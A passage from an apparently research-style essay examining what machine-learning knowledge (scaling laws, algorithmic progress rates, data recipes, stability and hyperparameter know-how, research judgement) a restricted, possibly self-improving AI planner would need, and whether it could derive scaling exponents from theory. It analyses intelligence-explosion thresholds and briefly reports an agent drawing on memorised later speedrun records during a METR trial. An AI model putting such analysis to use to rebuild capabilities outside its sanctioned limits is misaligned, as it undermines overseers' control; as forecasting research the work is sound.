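*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a strong version of this dependence into a forecasting model, in which spending on compute also leads to better algorithms. From the steady growth of compute and AI abilities between 2019 and 2025, the paper derives that the length of task AI can complete must grow in proportion to compute. The model rules out an explosion driven by software alone, but only by assumption, so it is not evidence against one.

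Cunningham and colleagues reply in an appendix that research may have favoured large scales because compute was growing. A laboratory that expected its next training run to be several times larger had good reason to look for methods that would help at that size rather than ones that helped only at its current size. With fixed compute, it might have found other improvements. The historical data can't show whether it would have, because compute grew throughout the period that all these estimates cover.

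Davidson accepts that scale-dependent improvements weaken the case for an intelligence explosion, but thinks the effect is small. In an invented example, a mixture-of-experts design gives a 1.1x gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4x gain at 10^25 FLOP. Someone who compares it with the earlier design only after years of growth in compute will wrongly attribute the whole 4x gain to the discovery. A company that measures its progress every year makes a much smaller error, because its compute grows only a little between measurements.

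He also proposes a correction, in which the company trains a model with its 2026 methods and the compute it used in 2025, then asks how much compute the 2025 methods would have needed to match the result. In his example, the 2025 methods would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^25, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5, down from 3.3.

Even that correction may matter for a forecast of self-improvement. Going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers the growth rate of efficiency by about 24 per cent, and r, the return to research, falls in proportion. An estimate of 1.2 would drop to 0.91, below the threshold of 1 for an explosion in the simplest models. These numbers are illustrative, but several published estimates of r are close enough to 1 for a correction of this size to move them across the threshold. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, also from Forethought, treats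 scale dependence as only weak evidence against extrapolating from past progress, and finds that it could support arguments for or against an explosion, depending on the rest of the model.

### The break in OpenAI's trend

Data from 2026 provided a test of extrapolation. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss record, leaving out the company's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

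A planner that extended the old line from February would have expected a fall of less than 0.02 by November. The new line fell by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. A planner that combined a scaling law with steady growth in effective compute would have done no better, because under a power law, steady growth removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss each year, so the yearly falls would shrink.

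This doesn't have to mean that research suddenly became seven times as productive, and gw (2026) proposes another explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After solving its pretraining problems, OpenAI could apply two years of ordinary discoveries together and then use the extra compute it had accumulated, perhaps in several steps. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. The explanation fits the record in one respect, since Mowshowitz dates the renewed improvement in pretraining to GPT-5.3, after a long flat period.

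The loss formula gives a rough idea of whether delayed gains would be enough. Suppose the company had missed two years in which algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year and compute grew 4.1-fold a year. Catching up would multiply its effective compute by about 150. With an exponent of 0.178, its reducible loss would fall to 41 per cent of its earlier level.

Whether this matches OpenAI's results depends on the irreducible loss for its code, which OpenAI has not published. Between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra the total loss fell from 0.904 to 0.761. These are the increases in effective compute that such a fall would imply:

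| Assumed irreducible loss | Reducible loss remaining | Increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 2.6-fold |
| 0.5 | 65% | 12-fold |
| 0.6 | 53% | 36-fold |
| 0.7 | 30% | about 880-fold |

Delayed gains of 150-fold would explain the whole fall as long as the irreducible loss is below about 0.66. The exponent comes from different text, so the exact limit means little, but gw's explanation passes the test for a wide range of irreducible losses. The table also shows that the loss record alone is a poor measure of algorithmic progress, because the same two points on OpenAI's chart could represent a modest improvement or an enormous one.

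If gw is right, the scaling law may have held throughout 2026 while the forecasts based on it failed because forecasters used the wrong inputs. A planner inside OpenAI that knew about the unused discoveries and idle compute could have predicted a large fall that an outsider could not have predicted from the published trend alone.

The speed-up in capabilities progress that came with reasoning models also broke a trend. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an analysis by Epoch AI, finds that the rate of progress rose by 90 per cent in April 2024. A line fitted to the previous two years would have predicted only about half of the improvement over the next two.

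### A rate is not a return

A planner most needs to know how much more progress it would get from more research, and it can't work this out from the historical rate alone, even if that rate is correct. Suppose two laboratories both improve their algorithmic efficiency threefold a year, but the first triples its research effort every year to achieve this, while the second increases its effort only 1.5-fold. In the first, r is 1, so over the long run each doubling of effort goes with a doubling of efficiency. In the second, r is 2.7, and each doubling of effort goes with a 6.5-fold gain.

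The return also depends on which kind of effort grows. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Quadrupling both inputs makes progress four times as fast. Quadrupling labour alone, which is closer to what a self-improving AI on fixed hardware could do, makes it only 2.1 times as fast.

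Tadepalli applies the model to a METR report that found Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. He argues that once AI had made its researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. If compute grew in proportion, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. A planner that accepted the 80 per cent figure would overestimate what more AI labour could achieve without more chips.

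Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, adds that some of the recent acceleration came from improvements becoming easier to find, as happened with reinforcement learning, rather than from more effort. He regards this as evidence of a higher return to research. Counterintuitively, someone who credits AI with less of the acceleration must attribute more of it to research having become more productive. But a return measured while reinforcement learning was new may not last once developers have used up the easiest gains.

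To separate these causes, a planner would need a record of the labour and experimental compute that went into each improvement, and of its compute-equivalent gain at a fixed scale. A laboratory could compile this record from its own files. A restricted system without one could measure a scaling exponent itself, but it would need years of research to learn how quickly research improves algorithms.

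## What other machine-learning knowledge would the planner need?

A planner that knew both the scaling exponent and the rate of algorithmic progress still could not start a training run. It would also have to choose the text, set the learning rate, keep the run stable, plan the reinforcement learning that follows, and pick which of its own research ideas to test. Some mistakes in these choices do more harm than a mistake in the loss formula.

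| Knowledge | Decision that suffers without it | Main obstacle to recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling law | How to split compute, and whether a larger run is worth the money | A series of well-tuned small runs |
| Data recipe | Which text to train on | Access to raw text, and small tests that may mislead |
| Stability know-how | How large a run to attempt | Faults that may appear only in large runs |
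| Hyperparameter rules | Learning rate and batch size for the large run | Some algebra and small runs |
| Reinforcement-learning recipe | How to train the model after pretraining | Long, noisy experiments |
| Research judgement | Which ideas to test | Results of many past experiments |

### Data recipes

A data recipe is a set of rules for collecting, filtering and mixing training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) estimates the gains from better data recipes and better model recipes. Patel and Han took a published model recipe (network design, optimiser and settings) and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained models with combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Because the training text varied, they compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests instead of by loss. At 10^19 FLOP, six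 years of improvements in data were equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of improvements in model recipes were equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data account for about two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. A planner with the 2025 model recipe and the 2019 text would need roughly twelve times the compute to match one with both from 2025. Using the wrong scaling law does much less harm at 10^19 FLOP. The model sizes given by the 2020 and 2022 laws differ there by at most a factor of two, and an error that large increases the compute needed by less than 20%.

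Patel and Han suggest that small models gain a lot from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, but large models may do better with more text of lower average quality. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so the developer has to repeat it many times, which hurts performance. The benefit of a good data recipe may therefore shrink with scale, while the harm from a wrong split between parameters and data grows.

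A planner could recover much of this knowledge by trial. The 2019 collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had upvoted. By 2025 developers were filtering far larger crawls with classifiers that predict which text will improve a model. Patel and Han cite a remark by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could find many such improvements by testing them. A test run of 10^19 FLOP takes under three hours on a machine performing 10^15 operations a second. But the planner can't test text it doesn't have, and the text that works best for small models may not work best for full-size ones.

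Skipping the tests and guessing would be unwise. *ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could predict which of three training recipes would work best on an invented dataset. The leading models were right about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the best of ten human researchers, who each answered a subset of the questions. On pairs of questions where changing only the dataset changed the winning recipe, the models' accuracy fell to between 46 and 50 per cent, largely because they tended to give the same answer both times.

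### Keeping large runs working

Patel and Han argue that model research contributed mainly by making larger runs possible, and they warn against concluding from the figure of 3.7 that it mattered less than data. As models and computer clusters grow, the adjustments to the parameters can grow uncontrollably or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and training can become impractically slow. Much model research has gone into removing these limits, for example with better starting values for the parameters and software that moves less data around inside the chip. A comparison at 10^19 FLOP leaves out almost all of this benefit, because the 2019 recipe still works at that size.

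The loss formula assumes that the run finishes. Suppose a planner has 10^25 FLOP but can't keep a run stable beyond 10^23. With the refitted Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, its reducible loss would be about 2.3 times what it had forecast (100^0.178). That is much more than the increase from any of the errors in splitting compute between parameters and data described in earlier sections.

This knowledge is hard to recover, because a fault that appears only at large scale can take a large run to discover. Early warning signs are also weak. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) assembled 682 real training runs, gave language models the settings, the code and the first fifth of each run, and asked them to forecast the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best model's typical error was about a third of the error from assuming the loss would stop changing. A curve-fitting program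 that was given no information about the experiment did nearly as well. But no method, with or without a language model, reliably picked out the runs that would later fail.

Past logs helped with the ordinary forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues added records of related runs to the prompt, the error in predicting loss curves fell by 39 per cent. An established laboratory has thousands of such logs, including logs of unpublished runs, while a newcomer has to produce its own.

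### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Trying twenty learning rates on its largest model would be too expensive for a developer, so it tunes a small model and converts the result. The conversion for width comes partly from algebra. Each output of a layer is a sum over all the layer's inputs. If the optimiser moves every weight by about the same amount in a helpful direction, doubling the number of inputs roughly doubles the change in the output. Halving the learning rate for that layer cancels the effect. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, describes μP (maximal update parametrisation), a method for deriving such rules for a whole network. It also describes the Step Law, which gives the best learning rate and batch size as power laws in the numbers of parameters and tokens.

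Hyperparameters are easier to adjust for a wider model than for a longer training run. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) finds that the best settings for a short run need further adjustment for a longer one. A planner that overlooked this could waste its main run. It could also get its scaling law wrong, as happened in 2020, when badly chosen settings for small models helped produce the wrong exponent. Hyperparameter rules take less work to recover than the rest of the practical knowledge, but the planner needs them before it can trust its own measurements of scaling.

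### Reinforcement-learning recipes

Khatri and colleagues found that some reinforcement-learning recipes have a higher performance ceiling than others. A planner with the wrong recipe could spend its whole budget approaching a lower ceiling than a better recipe would have.

Experiments at this stage can use far more compute than small pretraining runs. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 experiments that took 171,862 hours on H100 graphics processors. Pretraining experiments on a 100-million-parameter model averaged about 18 hours each, while experiments on reinforcement learning for code with a 7-billion-parameter model averaged about 407. The results are also noisier, and knowing how a change affects training helps more than skill at extrapolating curves. On reward curves, Zhao and colleagues' best curve-fitting program had only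 13 per cent less error than the simplest forecast, while the best language model had 43 per cent less. About a third of the language model's advantage came from reading the experiment's description and code.

### Judgement about which ideas will work

An AI can write research proposals much faster than it can test them, so its progress depends on which ones it chooses to test. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, tried to improve that choice. At each step, their research agent wrote 15 candidate solutions, a language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and the agent ran only the winner. Across 20 machine-learning tasks, this raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, or to 0.729 when the language model could run short pilot experiments before judging. Both versions reached the original agent's 24-hour score in about 15 hours. Always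 picking the candidate with the best validation score, which would have required running all 15, gave 0.748.

In a separate test on pairs of past solutions, leading models picked the better one about 65 to 67 per cent of the time by reasoning alone. Accuracy rose to 79 per cent with five minutes of pilot experiments and to 84 per cent with four hours. A planner can therefore make up for poor judgement with small experiments, and most of the benefit comes from the first few minutes.

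Foster and colleagues had their models rank candidates because the models were unreliable at predicting actual scores. This is a serious limitation for a planner, because a ranking doesn't show whether the best idea is worth the resources it needs. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could predict the effects of 269 ideas for improving or worsening a solution. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82 per cent of the time, but its predicted changes were typically about 60 per cent of the true size. A planner with that bias would undervalue its best ideas when comparing them with buying more chips.

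On well-defined problems, the best models now choose experiments better than human specialists. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had models and 24 human experts direct the same coding agent on eight research tasks. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Models are weaker at deciding whether a small improvement is real. The strongest humans repeated experiments to measure the noise, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did so in the transcripts the researchers read. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 model submissions and found no component new to the literature, but they found none in the experts' submissions either.

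All of these tests give the agent its goal. In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), agents read a recent paper, proposed five small experiments and ranked them by how worthwhile they were. An agent's first choice matched the experiment that a panel of language models valued most in 38 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent by chance. Taking the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well. Kanke also cites a METR assessment from early 2026, which found no evidence that any of four leading laboratories relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions, both of which a self-improving planner would have to do.

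Models can learn better judgement, but training a model only on the results of real experiments is expensive. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, estimated that it would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and more than $16 million. They made it cheaper by starting with 100 real experiments and having a second model predict most of the later results, with occasional checks against real results. Before this training, 70 per cent of a 27-billion-parameter model's proposals for improving ordinary language models made them worse. Afterwards, 39 per cent did, and its average proposal produced a larger gain than GPT-6-sol's, OpenAI's model.

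### What original ideas cost

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a rough price for ideas that nobody has written down. In this public contest, people compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. METR sorted the 77 records by where each idea came from:

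| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold |
| Invented during the contest | 1.6-fold |

Most of the gain came from knowledge that others had already published. METR then had a language model estimate the work behind each record. It estimated that an imported idea took about two hours for each 1 per cent of extra speed, and an invented one about eight times as long. These estimates are rough, because the model saw the finished code but little of the search that led to it. Two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. The public list of records includes only successes, so a newcomer could study all of it and still repeat the failures.

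AI agents have also made small contributions. METR compares them with people by an expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which human labour would achieve the same improvement as the agent. The agent is better value than people only below that budget. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on a March 2026 record by about 1.5 per cent. Its horizon is about $3,300, assuming that people need $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of improvement, but would be $120 if they needed only $1,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, but described them as mostly fiddling with settings. Newer models have since overtaken Opus 4.8.

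METR's earlier trials started from a 2024 record, but METR set them aside because the agents had learned too much about later records in training. One agent, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, then used ideas from those later records. METR thinks this probably made the results much better. Because the ideas had been published, the agent could use them with almost no work, even if they had taken a contributor days.

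### Prices or practical knowledge?

People who rank scaling laws first can argue that they are needed to measure the value of every other improvement. Even Patel and Han's figures of 12.0 and 3.7 depend on a curve of performance against compute.

Suppose a planner can spend $2 million on a data project that would remove 10 per cent of the reducible loss from a $10 million training run. With an exponent of 0.178, the project would reduce loss as much as using 1.81 times the compute (0.9^(−1/0.178)). That compute would cost an extra $8.1 million, so the data project is the better purchase. The planner needs some knowledge of scaling to work this out.

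The planner didn't need an accurate exponent, though. At 0.15 the equivalent hardware costs $10.2 million, and at 0.20 it costs $6.9 million, so the decision stays the same. The exponent would have to exceed 0.58 before buying chips became cheaper. Close decisions would need a better estimate, but a rough curve from the planner's own small runs would be enough for many others.

The opposing view is that scaling laws are compact and take little compute to find, while the knowledge that takes a lot of compute to gain is practical and largely unwritten. The Chinchilla formula has five constants, and Lourie and colleagues found a scaling law using models whose training times start at under an hour each on one processor. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' collection of experiments would have taken a single processor nearly 20 years.

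Some practical knowledge can be written down briefly, though. Ren and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 solve new questions, record general rules and track which ones worked. Twenty of these short rules lifted GPT-4o, a model from 2024, almost to the level of Opus 5 without them. Finding out which rules to trust took hundreds of training experiments. Practical knowledge of this kind and scaling laws are both easy to copy, but only scaling laws are also easy to discover. If missing knowledge is judged by the effort needed to replace it, the practical knowledge therefore matters more, even though a planner would need at least a rough scaling curve before it could compare its options.

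No experiment has removed one kind of machine-learning knowledge at a time and measured how much worse a system's plans became. Wang and colleagues came closest by asking 13 language models to rank proposed changes to the training of a small model, with and without records of earlier experiments on it. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without the records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. Giving one model the maximum time to reason, but no records, raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65.

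In their main test on that small model, the history held 320 experiments. At the model's average GPU time per experiment, these took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or roughly $14,000 at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume. Records from other models helped less, and could mislead a method that ignored the context. For example, a simple statistical program, given records in which similar changes had mostly helped, predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve a model. That model already used Muon, and the change made it worse.

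Wang and colleagues added or withheld all the records together, so their result can't separate the effect of knowing about data from that of knowing about optimisers or network design. Someone could sort such records by subject and withhold one subject at a time. Testing scaling laws this way would be harder, because the experiment would need a capable model that hadn't read about them, and today's leading models almost certainly have.

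## Could scaling laws be worked out from general statistics alone?

Suppose a system knows statistics and how neural networks work, but has never seen a scaling law and can't run experiments. To derive the loss formula, it would have to work out that error falls as a power law, how large the exponents are, and the values of the constants A, B and E. Given some assumptions about the data, the power law can be derived from theory, and perhaps a rough exponent can too. No theory has yielded the constants, and without them a planner can't tell how many tokens to use for each parameter.

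### What statisticians already knew

Power-law learning curves are much older than large language models. In 1993, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, in *Learning Curves*, modelled a classifier's test error as a fixed floor plus a term that shrinks as a power of the number of training examples. They wanted to know whether a new network for recognising handwritten digits was worth training for three weeks on all 60,000 examples. They forecast from three measurements on smaller training sets that its error would be less than half that of their existing network. After the full training, the result agreed well with the forecast.

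The theory behind their method gave exponents between 1/2 and 1, both familiar in statistics. The average of n independent measurements is typically wrong by an amount proportional to 1/√n, and the square of that error is proportional to 1/n. Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning Curve Theory* that almost any model with a fixed number of parameters ends up with one of these two exponents once it has plenty of data. Language models learn more slowly. With an exponent of 1/2, a hundred times as much data cuts the reducible error tenfold, but with the refitted Chinchilla exponent for data, 0.366, it cuts the error only 5.4-fold. Cortes and colleagues had also noticed that harder tasks had smaller exponents, which no theory they knew could explain.

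Another classical result does give small exponents. To approximate a smooth function of d variables, one can divide the input space into equal cells and use one value in each. Halving the width of the cells roughly halves the error but takes 2^d times as many cells, so with m cells the error falls as m^(−1/d). If the function's first k derivatives are bounded, better methods achieve m^(−k/d), and no reasonable method can beat that without further assumptions. With k equal to 2, the exponent is 0.5 in four dimensions and 0.05 in forty.

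A system that knew this could expect a power law with a small exponent only if it assumed the function was smooth. Without assumptions about the data, statistics guarantees very little. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) recount a result that for any learning method, some distribution of data makes its error approach the minimum as slowly as one likes.

### Counting the dimensions of data

A language model's input can run to thousands of tokens, so using the number of inputs as d would give an exponent close to zero. Sharma and Kaplan (2020) proposed in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* that a network maps its inputs onto a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions, and that d should be the dimension of that surface.

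Their argument extends the one about cells. A network with N parameters can divide the surface into about N regions, each of width s proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a flat piece to a smooth curve in each region, the error is proportional to s². The usual measures of loss grow with the square of a small error, so the loss is proportional to s⁴, or N^(−4/d).

Sharma and Kaplan tested this on artificial tasks in which one network generated the answers from 2 to 19 inputs and other networks learned to imitate it. The exponents closely matched 4/d. The match was worse for language. The exponent of 0.076 from the 2020 scaling study implies about 53 dimensions, but they measured at least 90 inside a small GPT-2 model. A planner that used 90 would predict an exponent of 0.044 and expect halving the loss to take about six million times as many parameters, instead of about 9,000 times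 as many.

This gap is consistent with the theory, which predicts only that the exponent should be at least about 4/d. Networks can learn faster when the data have a simpler structure than a general smooth function. But a bound this loose is little use for setting a budget, and measuring d required a trained network.

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the account to the amount of data and identified conditions in which the exponent is 1 whatever the task, such as a small model with far more examples than parameters. In those conditions the remaining error comes from chance variation in the training sample, and experiments on several datasets agreed with the prediction. Large models usually train under other conditions, where the error depends on how finely the network can divide the surface, and the exponent is again proportional to 1/d. The exponent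 matched measured dimensions less clearly on real images than on artificial tasks. Adding noise to the images changed the exponent strongly, while merging their categories into broader ones left it unchanged. If the exponent depends on the inputs in this way, a system can't calculate it from the network's design.

### A derivation from rare features

Hutter's model needs no geometry. Each example contains one feature from an infinite list, and that feature determines the correct answer. The learner memorises the answer for every feature it sees, so it makes an error only when an example contains a new one.

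Suppose the k-th most common feature appears with probability p_k = c/k^(1+a), where c and a are positive constants. The next example has feature k with probability p_k, and the chance that none of the n earlier examples had it is (1 − p_k)^n. The expected error is therefore the sum over all features of:

p_k × (1 − p_k)^n

When p_k is small, the second factor is roughly e^(−n × p_k). It is close to 0 for features much more common than 1 in n, which the learner has almost certainly seen, and close to 1 for features much rarer than that. The boundary lies near the rank K at which p_K = 1/n. Solving c/K^(1+a) = 1/n gives:

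K = (cn)^(1/(1+a))

The error is roughly the total probability of the features beyond K. Replacing the sum with an integral gives (c/a) × K^(−a), and substituting for K gives:

error ∝ n^(−a/(1+a))

The result is a power law even though the learner does nothing but memorise. Hutter's fuller calculation gives the same exponent and also the constant in front. For a = 0.1, the error is about 1.18 × n^(−0.091), which is 63 per cent after a thousand examples, 34 per cent after a million and 18 per cent after a billion. The table shows how much the returns to data depend on a:

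| a | Exponent a/(1+a) | Increase in data that halves the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4-fold |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 8-fold |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 32-fold |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 2,048-fold |
| 0.05 | 0.048 | about 2.1 million-fold |

Setting a to 0.1 gives almost the exponent of 0.095 that Kaplan and colleagues measured for data in 2020, but a system that had never seen that measurement would have no reason to choose 0.1. The obvious way to estimate a is from word frequencies, which follow Zipf's law, meaning that the k-th most common word appears roughly in proportion to 1/k. That gives a value of about zero for a, where the formula stops working. Small differences in a also matter. In the last two rows of the table, a differs by only 0.05, but the data needed to halve the error differs by a factor of about a thousand.

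The power law also depends on a long tail of rare features. If there are only m features, all equally common, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the exponent is 1, much larger than most experiments find. Hutter calls his model totally unrealistic as an account of deep learning, though he thinks it captures at least one true reason for the laws. He doesn't know whether the relation between a and the exponent holds outside his model.

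### From features to skills

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, applied a similar idea to language models. They replaced features with "quanta", which are separate pieces of knowledge or skill, such as continuing a numbered list. In their model, a network learns the most frequently useful quanta first, and the frequency of the kth most useful quantum is proportional to k^(−(1+a)).

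If each skill takes up the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters learns a number of skills proportional to N, and the skills it lacks add a loss proportional to N^(−a). If each skill also needs a certain number of examples, the loss falls with data as D^(−a/(1+a)), as in Hutter's model. Average loss can therefore fall smoothly over a tenfold increase in scale while individual skills appear suddenly.

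The model also implies how to split a compute budget between parameters and data. Learning n skills requires parameters proportional to n and data proportional to n^(1+a), so compute C grows as n^(2+a) and the best model size grows as C^(1/(2+a)). With a at 0.083, that is C^0.48, close to the result of Hoffmann and colleagues. Any positive a gives an exponent below one half, so a planner that trusted this model would have rejected the 2020 estimate of C^0.73. It still wouldn't know how many parameters to use for a given budget, because that depends on how many parameters and examples each skill needs.

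To test the theory, Michaud and colleagues measured how loss fell with size in the Pythia family of open models and found an exponent of 0.083. If the theory is right, the frequencies of the skills should fall with a slope of −1.083. They grouped 10,000 tokens by how similarly each one would adjust the smallest model's parameters, assuming that similar adjustments indicate a shared skill. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of about −1.24, which they considered compatible with the theory because the method was uncertain by at least 0.2.

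The same measurement would have been of little use as a forecast, because a slope of −1.24 ± 0.2 allows any parameter exponent from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes both the 2020 value of 0.076 and the 0.348 of the refitted Chinchilla formula.

### Predicting the exponent from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, February 2026) came much closer. It starts from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as n^(−b). With P training tokens, chance produces false correlations of about P^(−1/2), which hide any weaker real ones. The greatest useful distance therefore grows as P^(1/(2b)).

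Looking further back makes the next token easier to predict. If the avoidable uncertainty falls with the length of the context as n^(−g), the reducible loss falls as P^(−g/(2b)). The team estimated both quantities for two collections, TinyStories, which consists of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText, which comes from Wikipedia:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening of links between tokens (b) | 0.88 | 0.94 |
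| Fall in uncertainty with context (g) | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent for data | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On WikiText, training on a hundred times as much text should let a model use context from about 12 times as far back and cut its reducible loss to 52 per cent of the original. The team then trained small transformers from scratch and measured the exponents. These matched the predictions within their margins of error when fitted to all eight points on the WikiText curve, and to as many as 10 of the first 12 points on the TinyStories curve.

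This is the best evidence that someone could predict an exponent before measuring a scaling curve, but the system in this thought experiment could not have made this prediction. It could find b by counting pairs of tokens in a large text, but Cagnetta and colleagues estimated g from language models they had already trained. An older study they cite estimated g with compression software instead, mostly on news articles, and got 0.23. Using that figure in the WikiText calculation gives an exponent of 0.12 instead of 0.14, so a system with text and ordinary software might get fairly close.

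The margin of error still matters for planning, because across the predicted range for WikiText, halving the reducible loss could take from 65 to 390 times as much data. The theory also covers only models large enough that only data limits their performance, and the experiments tested it over distances of a few tens of tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

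Other routes from text to exponents give less consistent answers. Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, proves a chain of results leading from word frequencies to scaling laws. One link is Wolfgang Hilberg's hypothesis, from around 1990, that part of the information in a text grows as a power h of the text's length. The exponents should then be 1 − h for data and (1 − h)/h for parameters. Estimates made with compression software put h at about 0.8, which gives exponents of 0.20 and 0.25. Dębowski compares these with the much lower values of Kaplan and colleagues, 0.095 and 0.076. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.366 and 0.348, are a fairer comparison because, like the predicted exponents, they describe only the reducible loss, and they are well above the prediction.

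*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) used language models to estimate how much information neighbouring stretches of text share, and found h between 0.56 and 0.66. The exponent for data would then be between 0.34 and 0.44 by the same formula. The prediction can therefore differ by roughly a factor of two depending on how h is measured, and a system without a scaling curve would have no way to tell which method to trust.

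Word frequencies may also be the wrong place to start. *Learning curves theory of hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* studied artificial languages whose sentences had nested structure, like phrases within clauses. When networks classified sentences, the frequencies of the grammatical rules controlled the exponent, as Hutter's model would suggest. But the nested structure alone determined the exponent when networks predicted the next token, as language models do.

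### Fixed exponents and unknown constants

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents hardly depend on the data. In their view, loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of the function that turns a network's output into probabilities. Loss also falls in inverse proportion to the network's width, because the network has to represent many concepts in few dimensions, and in inverse proportion to its number of layers, because the layers average out one another's errors. Together these relationships give an exponent of 1/3 for parameters and data, and 1/6 for compute. The refitted Chinchilla exponents are close, at 0.348, 0.366 and 0.178.

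If Liu and Gore are right, a system could in principle work out the exponents from the network's design without measuring any text. But their reasoning about layers allows an exponent of either 1 or 3, and they chose 1 because of how trained language models behave. They present the whole scheme as a hypothesis that needs more testing.

Even if the planner knew the exponents exactly, it would not know the constants. When both exponents are 1/3, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)³, where A and B are the constants in the parameter and data terms of the loss formula. If the planner's estimate of B/A is wrong by a factor of 2, its ratio of tokens to parameters is wrong by a factor of 8. At a fixed compute budget, the model is then 2.8 times too large or too small, and reaching the same loss as a model of the best size takes about 42 per cent more compute. If the estimate is wrong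 by a factor of 10, it takes about 28 times as much compute.

These theories don't guarantee that the estimate would be within even a factor of 10. Liu and Gore expect the constants to vary with the data and the network's design, and they call for research into what determines them. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that different networks will share an exponent but may have substantially different constants.

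### Theories that came after the measurements

Nearly all of this work tries to explain results its authors already knew. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported power laws in translation, language, images and speech, and noted that theory had not yet explained their exponents. Jared Kaplan worked on both the 2020 scaling study and the data-manifold theory meant to explain that study's exponent, among others. Hutter began with OpenAI's results and looked for the simplest model that could produce a power law with any exponent.

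That flexibility is useful in an explanation but not in a forecast. Someone who knows that the exponent is 0.095 can choose a = 0.1 or look for a surface with the right number of dimensions. A system that didn't know it would have to choose between 1/2, 1, 4/d, a/(1+a) and 1/3, each with a respectable argument behind it. Many of the arguments also assume a power law somewhere in the data, and *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) points out that this doesn't explain why the data have that structure.

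Some historical evidence points the other way. Dębowski described a process equivalent to Hutter's model in earlier work on the statistics of language, and says Hutter later rediscovered it. People working separately can therefore find the mathematics, and the central derivation takes only a few lines. But a reason to apply it to neural networks was missing, and by Dębowski's account Hutter was the first to do so, after others had published the measurements.

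A system that did make the connection would need fewer experiments. The Chinchilla formula has five unknown numbers. If theory fixed both exponents, only A, B and E would remain, and in principle three accurate training runs with different combinations of model size and data could determine them.

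## How small an experiment is enough to rediscover a scaling law?

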